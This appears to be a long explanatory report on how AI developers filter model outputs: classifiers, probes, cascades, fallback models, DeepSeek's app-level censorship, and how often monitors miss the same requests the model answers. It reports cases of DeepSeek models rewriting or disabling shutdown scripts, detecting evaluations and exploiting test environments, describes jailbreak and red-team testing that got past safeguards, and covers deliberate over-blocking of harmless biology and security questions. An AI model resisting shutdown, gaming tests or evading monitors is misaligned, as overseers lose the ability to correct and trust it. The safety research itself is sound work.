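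OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. On ToxicChat, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 79.3, below the 82.8 that the far smaller Qwen3Guard scored in its better mode, although the two applied different policies. Reasoning also takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing. The company therefore runs Safety Reasoner only on content that small, fast classifiers have flagged, much as it does with Astra's monitors. Sometimes Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user already sees the reply, and OpenAI steps in afterwards if the model finds a problem.

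### Why a 1% error rate is too high

Harmful requests make up a far larger share of public tests than of ordinary traffic. Rao and colleagues, for example, compared guard models on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Real users mostly ask about recipes, code and homework, so even the earlier example, in which 2% of requests were harmful, understates the problem.

Suppose 100 of one million requests are harmful and a classifier catches 90 of them. Its false positive rate determines how many of the 999,900 harmless requests it blocks by mistake.

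| False positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |

If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, more than 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. At 0.1%, 11 in 12 are. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier could wrongly block only about one in 11,000 harmless requests. This is why developers argue over hundredths of a percentage point, and why a block is weak evidence that a user meant harm.

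The mistakes also don't fall evenly on users. A filter for biological weapons may often block a virologist but will almost never block someone who asks about pasta, so the average error rate over all traffic doesn't show how often virologists are wrongly blocked.

### Judging the exchange while the reply is being written

A classifier that waits for the full reply either delays the user or acts after the user has read the text. Streaming classifiers avoid this by updating their score as each token appears.

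In January 2025 Anthropic introduced a pair of classifiers, one that checks requests and one that checks replies as they are generated. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of kinds of content that are permitted, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, or forbidden, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. They then had a model without refusal training write requests and replies of both kinds, and translated, paraphrased and disguised them. The classifiers, which are language models, learned from this synthetic data and from a pool of harmless conversations. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new data.

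At each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the reply stops. In one test, a system with the classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. It needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

Bugs in the surrounding software can also undermine a classifier. In an earlier trial with paid attackers, one participant seemed to have defeated the system completely because a bug in the deployment code kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised a flag.

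The Qwen team also built a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which required finding the token at which a reply becomes harmful. The team cut replies off at each token and had several models continue them. It chose the first token after which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe and a judge model agreed that the text so far was already unsafe. When people marked the first bad sentence in 813 replies, the classifier's first flag fell in the same sentence about 86% of the time. The streaming version was roughly two points less accurate than the version that sees the complete reply.

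The output classifier in Anthropic's original pair never saw the request, and attackers found exchanges in which neither the request nor the reply looked dangerous by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one exchange classifier. It first checks the request and then, as the reply grows, checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. It was trained on the same kind of data as before, but it is a larger model than the old output classifier, so the safeguards took 50% more compute to run.

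### Probes

All of these classifiers process the text from the beginning, although the main model has already done so. The four guard models tested in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), including Llama Guard 3, had only the raw text to go on. A probe instead takes its input from the activations that the main model computes anyway. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results:

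score = w · activations + b

P(harmful) = σ(score)

Here w is the list of learned numbers, b is a constant and σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation needed for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all layers needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. The probe needs roughly 20,000 times fewer calculations, so the computation it adds is negligible.

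The difficulty lies in training. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. If a harmful reply and a harmless one open with the same sentence, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that sentence, though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not trigger a block. They also gave each token a weight in the loss that grows with its score:

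weight of a token ∝ exp(averaged score / τ)

The constant τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A token with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The harmless opening therefore has almost no influence, and training concentrates on the passages that the probe scores as likely harmful. A mistakenly high score in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one false alarm stops the reply.

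On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It almost matched a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on every request and sends only the suspicious ones to a second check that uses more. The first check can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second look instead of a block. In the example of one million requests, suppose the first check flags 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The second check then examines about 50,000 requests instead of a million. If it wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless requests that reach it, that makes about 1,000 mistaken blocks, an overall rate of 0.1%. But the five harmful requests that the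 first check missed never reach the second, so improving the second check would not catch them.

OpenAI's first check, described earlier for Astra, looks for a topic such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, both stages were language models. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and the first stage used 77% of the computation.

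With a probe, that first stage takes almost no compute. The probe also helps with the final decision, because a probe and a text classifier share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers do. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers.

To compare the designs at equal strictness, the researchers set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, running a probe and using the small classifier only when needed stopped more attacks than running the small classifier on everything, with about one hundredth of the computation.

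That hundredfold reduction in compute was measured on a test set. The production version reduces compute about fortyfold relative to the older exchange classifier, which uses more compute. In December 2025, Anthropic measured the production version, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, on real traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live system. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

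Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to try to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
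|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The probe system clearly uses less compute. The ranking by robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the rate found for the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would produce one or two vulnerabilities, so finding one in the probe system doesn't show that it is stronger. The rewards and questions also changed between rounds, and the systems protected different Claude models.

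About 1,700 hours of attacks on the production system produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on all eight questions. This result has limits, because the paid attackers also found none for the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The first generation's paid trial also produced none, but Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty found one.

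### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind tried a similar approach on cyberattacks, a harder subject because requests for help with an attack look very much like those of security staff who defend the same systems. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot the attack requests using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included attack requests that security experts had collected and labelled, harmless security questions that resemble them, staged conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and ordinary traffic. These probes check only what the user sends, so they can't catch a reply that becomes harmful partway through.

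Very long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful request of 90 tokens makes up 0.01% of the average in the tests' long prompts, which had over 900,000 tokens on average. The simple probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in such prompts. Taking the highest score instead nearly eliminated the misses, but in a prompt that long some harmless token often scores high, and one such probe flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a probe that averages scores over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest window average. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones.

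To set thresholds and compare methods, they combined all the error rates into one score, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Lower scores are better. The chosen probe scored 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier, scored 2.04%, and the smaller Flash-Lite scored 3.71%. The probe came close to a full language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

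Their cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It lets through requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends only the rest to a language model. When Flash handled 8% of requests, the combined error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and overlap for most settings, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

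The chosen probe still missed 42% of attack requests that another Gemini model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has nevertheless put such probes into Gemini's public products, where they add almost nothing to the cost of each request.

### Where a probe belongs

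Probes fall between the model's own refusals and outside filters. A guard model can check the text of any chatbot, but a probe uses activations that the chatbot's model has already computed, and it works only with the model it was trained on. Anthropic's production probe, for example, reads the activations of Sonnet 4.5. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which helps explain why a probe can flag a request that the model is about to answer.

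A probe's learned numbers are separate from the model's weights, and the probe reads the model's activations without changing them. The model therefore writes the same reply with or without a probe, unless other software acts on the probe's score. An operator can leave the probe out and still have a complete model.

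## What does a developer gain and lose by keeping the filter outside the model?

When the filter is separate software, a developer can offer one model under several sets of restrictions. Anthropic has done this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 since launching them on June 9, 2026. According to their *System Card* (2026), the two have "the same underlying model weights", and Fable 5 adds safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

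Suppose two customers ask for help attacking the same piece of software. Mythos 5 answers one of them, while Fable 5 passes the other's request to a weaker model. The two products have identical weights, so the difference comes from the classifiers and the software that acts on their results. The shared model may still refuse some requests by itself, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists training the model to decline dangerous requests among the company's defences.

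Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two upgrades. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again calls the two "the same underlying model". Mythos does not remove every safeguard for every user. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic offered cyberdefenders a version without the cyber safeguards at launch, and planned to offer selected biologists one without the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeping the cyber ones.

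### Launching first and narrowing the filter later

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5 it extended the block to almost all of biology and sent those requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

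Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access to the model by weeks or months. A broad filter let everyone outside biology use the model in the meantime. In the company's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

In early August Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The new classifier reached Anthropic's apps and developer platform on August 6, and the versions of Fable 5 sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to get it later.

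Fable 5 now answers many more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and gives doctors more help with clinical work. It still hands over requests that Anthropic considers dual-use (useful for both good and harmful ends), including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. For this reason, the company says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

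The 85% figure means that about 15 of every 100 earlier fallbacks remain. It doesn't show how many of those 15 are mistakes, or whether the narrower classifier misses more harmful requests, though Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use content. A large cut was also easier because nearly everything was blocked at first.

### Tightening one domain in under three weeks

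Anthropic had already used the same flexibility to tighten its safeguards. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new cyber classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

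The episode is better evidence that a developer can change a filter quickly than that the change prevented serious harm. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A developer can also make quick repairs without a classifier. In testing before the launch, the shared model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website, and left fixing the model itself to future training.

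### Different strictness for different models and users

An outside filter also lets a developer choose how strict to be for each subject and model. The table combines the current rules for Fable 5.2, from Anthropic's help page, with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier language models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
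|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Goes to Opus 4.8 | Goes to Opus 5 | Goes to Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Goes to Opus 4.8 | Goes to Opus 5 | Goes to Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Goes to Opus 4.8 | No fallback, though narrower safeguards apply | No fallback | Blocked |

The differences depend on each model's abilities. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious risk in biology, so Opus 5 can answer biology questions redirected from Fable 5. Opus 5 is too capable at offensive hacking to take those requests, so they go to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, and Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

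A developer can give vetted users looser settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* invites security teams to apply to its Cyber Verification Program and life scientists to its Life Sciences Verification Program. Members of the second program still have safeguards, but these are more permissive for biology. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, are the only difference between Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

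This would be much harder with trained refusals alone. A developer could train one model for the public and another for vetted laboratories, or train a single model to refuse less when the system prompt identifies the user as a virologist. The second option would work only if the model followed its instructions correctly and nobody else could write that line.

### Blocking harmless questions on purpose

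Users noticed the over-blocking at once. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that it became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Even after the August change, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Some of these blocks are classifier errors, but many are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It reasons that many jailbreaks are narrow and move the boundary of what the model will answer only slightly. If that boundary lies well inside harmless territory, a small shift gives an attacker only harmless answers. To make attacks harder, Anthropic set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, so people with ordinary questions about biology or security lost access to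 the best model. Fallbacks were rare across all users at launch, but a working biologist would probably have encountered one in most sessions.

The filter can also lower performance on work unrelated to the forbidden subject. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to Anthropic's own results for version 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. A footnote attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although, according to paddo, the tasks involved no cybersecurity. For version 5.2, Anthropic lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, a gap of only 0.7 points. The two tests are different, so the smaller gap doesn't establish that the filter has improved.

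Falling back to a weaker model limits the dangerous knowledge an attacker can extract, but the weaker model may also be easier to manipulate. In Anthropic's own attack tests of version 5.1, paddo notes, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

### Who pays for the extra computing

Anthropic gives no figure for the cost of running classifiers on every Fable request, but its newer probe-based designs need far less computing than its first classifiers did.

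A fallback adds costs because a second model has to process the conversation. Providers usually save some of a model's work on the earlier part of a conversation so that the next reply takes less computing. Opus cannot reuse the work saved for Fable, so Anthropic gives users a credit to cover the extra cost.

Users bear some of the other costs. If a classifier stops a reply partway through, the customer pays for the request and the text produced so far, and then separately for the answer from Opus. Anthropic also charges for requests blocked before any reply begins by its classifiers for biology, AI development and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), even if the request was harmless. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false positive rates are lowest in these categories.

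### The restriction that users could not see

Users can't examine an outside filter. They see a notice when a classifier fires, but they can't test the classifier separately from the product or see how close a request came to the threshold. The provider can also change the filter without renaming the product. After Fable 5 returned in July, many users were convinced that the model had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company took a day to establish that the weights were the same and that the cause was a classifier sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

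For one subject, frontier AI development, Anthropic originally planned to restrict requests without telling users. The first version of the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said the safeguards on requests such as building the infrastructure used to train large models would "not be visible to the user". The safeguards would make Fable's answers less effective, through methods such as rewriting the prompt or applying steering vectors, instead of switching to another model. A steering vector pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs, much as researchers amplify or suppress the refusal direction. This changes what the model writes without changing its weights.

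Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable would help other developers more quickly build AI systems as risky as Anthropic's own, possibly with weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that enforcing this rule automatically would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it. The company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

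Hiding a restriction can also be useful, because a visible block shows people trying to evade the filter that they need to disguise their requests differently. But a hidden restriction harms honest users in a way a refusal doesn't. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the problem is hard, the model is weak or the provider has interfered, and may build on the answer without knowing. Anyone who measured Fable's skill at AI research would also get misleading results.

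People who otherwise disagree about AI safety objected within hours, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in "an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

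Anthropic apologised the day after the launch, and a spokesperson told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". By June 11 it had revised the system card to say that these requests would visibly fall back to an Opus model, as they still do on Fable 5.2. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The revision addresses Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint, because Anthropic still decides who may use its strongest model for this work. The reversal also depended on disclosure. Critics learned of the hidden restriction from a paragraph in a 319-page Anthropic document. The restriction affected so little traffic that outsiders might have taken a long time to detect it from the answers alone.

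### What someone with the weights would have

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, but it considers theft a risk. It writes that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It says it does not believe that such attackers are prioritising this, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market.

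Someone who stole the model file would get the shared model without Fable 5's cyber filter, biology filter or fallback. The only remaining safeguard would be the model's trained refusals, which the thief could try to remove. The same would be true of a copy that Anthropic published itself.

Fable 5's test results would also be of little use in predicting how such a copy behaves, because they depend on the filters as well as the model. One outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful cyberattack requests in single messages and found that it complied with none, even when the tester used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours (Anthropic).

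The June cyber classifier and the August biology classifier didn't change the weights, so neither would block requests to a leaked copy. Anthropic could block almost all biology in June and allow much of it in August because every request passed through systems it controlled. A developer that publishes its weights has to decide before release how the model should handle biology, because it can't tighten the rules on copies that other people hold.

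## Which layer does the refusing in practice, and do the layers miss the same requests?

Anthropic can check its own records to see whether a classifier or the model stopped a request. Outsiders have to infer this from how the product behaves.

### Telling the layers apart from outside

With an open-weight model, an outsider can put the same question to the company's app and to a downloaded copy. If the app blocks the question and the download answers it, something on the company's servers blocked it. If both refuse in much the same words, the refusal probably comes from the weights. The comparison works only if the app and the download use the same model with similar system prompts and settings.

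A closed model's weights can't be downloaded, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between those weights and the model's filters "empirically opaque". Developers who use Claude's API still get some information from the stop reason and its policy category, which is "cyber" in an AWS example. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists even the small model Haiku 5.5 as having classifiers that can decline a request. Google's codes for Gemini are less informative. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, one code points to a filter that customers can't adjust, which mostly catches child sexual abuse material, and another means only that the reason is unspecified.

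Anthropic's page on streaming refusals treats a refusal by the model itself as ordinary text. But Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* states that refusals by the model and by a classifier both carry the stop reason "refusal", and that the category shows which classifier intervened. A developer who wants to count the two separately is safer checking the category than relying on the stop reason alone.

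Customers can also check which layer is refusing by switching filters off, if the provider allows it. In August 2025, a developer using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service had disabled the content filters and still received "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." Jha (2025), replying on Microsoft's support forum, thought the model itself was probably refusing. This isn't certain, because a provider may also run checks that customers can't turn off.

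Running many requests with filters on and off also shows how the layers overlap. Some requests get past only the model, some get past only the filter, and some get past both. Only requests that get past both produce harmful answers, and their number depends on whether the two layers tend to miss the same requests.

### What DeepSeek's app deleted and what R1 declined

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025 with downloadable weights, shows how easily people can blame the wrong layer. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) asked the DeepSeek app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The app began to show an answer about the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with a message that the subject was beyond its current scope. It did the same with a question about the Uyghurs. A language model can only add text to its reply, so other software must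 have removed the answer.

Meyer then ran a version of R1 on a laptop, and it answered both questions. It also gave information about Xi Jinping but declined to say whether he had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. Based on such experiences, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reported more broadly that censorship seemed to be absent when people ran the model locally.

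That was wrong about R1 itself. The full model is far too large for a laptop, so DeepSeek had also distilled it into six smaller Qwen and Llama models, using about 800,000 examples. These inherited much of R1's reasoning skill, but the laptop model's weights were different from those of the model behind the app, so the comparison could not show what R1's own weights would do.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested the full R1 model. They collected questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and removed any that three other companies' models flagged as unsafe, to leave out requests that most models would refuse. They then kept only the 10,030 that R1 would not answer properly, so that total doesn't show how often R1 censors. To measure that, they wrote 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 subjects. R1 censored over 90% of the questions on each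 of 86 subjects, including every question on 66 of them.

In the main set, 97.3% of these replies skipped the usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to the Chinese government, and only 2.7% declined outright. A test that searched for apologies would have missed nearly all of these replies. When Naseh and colleagues translated the same questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

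The six distilled models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 questions, which explains the laptop results. Distillation can pass on censorship if the training examples contain it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, and the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Ten examples with one fixed refusal sentence produced a censorship rate of 98.5%, compared with 82% for ten stock statements. DeepSeek's own examples probably contained very few political refusals.

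R1 therefore had political restrictions in two places. The app's software deleted answers the model had already written, and the weights also produced stock statements and refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a subtler pattern, in which R1 mentioned sensitive terms in its reasoning but left them out of its answer. The paper allows for either internal filtering or training as the cause. Training seems more likely, because a filter that retracts whole replies would not leave a coherent answer with only the sensitive parts missing.

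### DeepSeek's results with and without its filter

DeepSeek later described the software around R1 and measured its effect in the safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to the report, the official service compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's reply to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with 11 safety standards. These cover subjects such as violence, privacy and illegal activity, and one requires replies to comply with local policies and laws. The system may retract the exchange, depending on V3's assessment. This fits what Meyer saw, since the check happens after R1 has written its reply.

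DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 with and without this risk-control system on 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. It then combined the questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and in a sample its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time.

| Model and test | Unsafe replies, model alone | Unsafe replies, with risk control | Refusals, model alone | Refusals, with risk control |
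|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, plain questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| R1, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| V3, plain questions | 17.6% | 5.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| V3, jailbreaks | 36.4% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |

Under jailbreaks, R1 alone refused about 2% of the time, so the outside system produced almost all of the refusals that users of the official service would have seen. R1 alone was the least safe of the models DeepSeek compared, although the service looked very safe in this test.

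The system also blocked some acceptable replies. On plain questions, it cut R1's unsafe replies by 16.7 percentage points but raised refusals by 21.7 points. The other 5 points of refusals replaced replies that the judge had rated safe.

The keyword list may be a weak point, because a question with none of the listed words never reaches V3. DeepSeek's jailbreak test probably did not test this step hard, since it added jailbreaks to the questions without changing their original wording. The system removed about two thirds of R1's unsafe replies on plain questions, compared with 95% under jailbreaks.

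Some of R1's poor results involve less dangerous requests. On HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety without risk control and 89.3 with it. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the low score largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. The score without risk control rose to 58.0 when R1's reasoning was hidden, so some of the unsafe material appeared only in the reasoning.

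DeepSeek also compared R1 with closed models, but the results for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude include the effects of any filters their companies ran. It would be fair to compare these results with those for R1 plus its risk-control system, but they don't show that the closed models' weights are safer than R1's.

### An outside test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a more recent test by the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, separates the layers in a current model. It appeared in November and examined the August version of DeepSeek's flagship. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether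 V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek did not respond to a newspaper's request for comment.

The testers ran the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails. They covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compared the model with its April version and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also checked the logs of ability tests for refusals, because a model that declines a task can appear unable to do it.

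V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and could make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. It knew a lot of chemistry but did not match the strongest models. It was worse at covert manipulation than the April version. It was also more inclined than that version to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less inclined to do so than the other models. It showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

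Guardrails made a large difference to how V4 Pro behaved. Without them, the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% when they were on. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance to such attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI found that, with guardrails on, the model was as safe as comparable open-weight models or safer. Anyone who downloads V4 Pro gets it without guardrails unless they add them.

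The shutdown figures need the most caution. Concordia AI saw frequent signs that the model recognised it was being tested, including on a benchmark of shutdown resistance, and warns readers to interpret those results carefully. A model that notices a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary work, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The testers also saw the model look for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving some problems normally.

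A drop from 40% to 12% also doesn't show that a classifier blocked the rest, because a guardrail can be an instruction given to the model. An instruction alone had a large effect when Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, tested the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the public API without funding from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun AI also warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated.

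### When the model and the filter miss the same requests

Suppose a model and a filter each fail to stop 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. If they fail on the same requests, all 10% get through, and the filter adds no protection.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured where real systems fall between these extremes. The study took 647 harmful requests from three public tests and worded each one three ways (indirect, direct and blunt) without changing what it asked for. It sent every version to Google's Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the requests in the indirect wording, 71 in the direct and 12 in the blunt.

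Karne then ran seven monitors, a term that covers classifiers and probes. Four were guard models that read only the request's text: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Two were probes on Gemma's activations. The last, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from real conversations.

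All seven had higher recall on the requests that Gemma refused than on those it answered, at every level of wording. The middle level gives a simple way to see what this costs. Qwen3Guard flagged 89% of all 647 requests in the direct wording, so it missed 11%. If its mistakes had nothing to do with Gemma's, it would also have missed about 11% of the 71 requests that Gemma answered:

expected to get past both = 71 × (1 − 0.89) ≈ 8

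But Qwen3Guard's recall on those 71 requests was only 69%:

actually got past both = 71 × (1 − 0.69) ≈ 22

Almost three times as many requests got past both layers as expected from the headline recall of 89%. The same calculation gives similar or larger gaps for the other monitors.

| Monitor | Share of all requests flagged | Recall on the 576 refused | Recall on the 71 answered | Expected to get past both | Actually got past both |
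|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 83% | 35% | 16 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard | 89% | 91% | 69% | 8 | 22 |
| WildGuard | 88% | 89% | 73% | 9 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 74% | 78% | 39% | 18 | 43 |
| Linear probe | 79% | 84% | 35% | 15 | 46 |
| Attention probe | 94% | 97% | 68% | 4 | 23 |
| Latent Guard | 72% | 78% | 28% | 20 | 51 |

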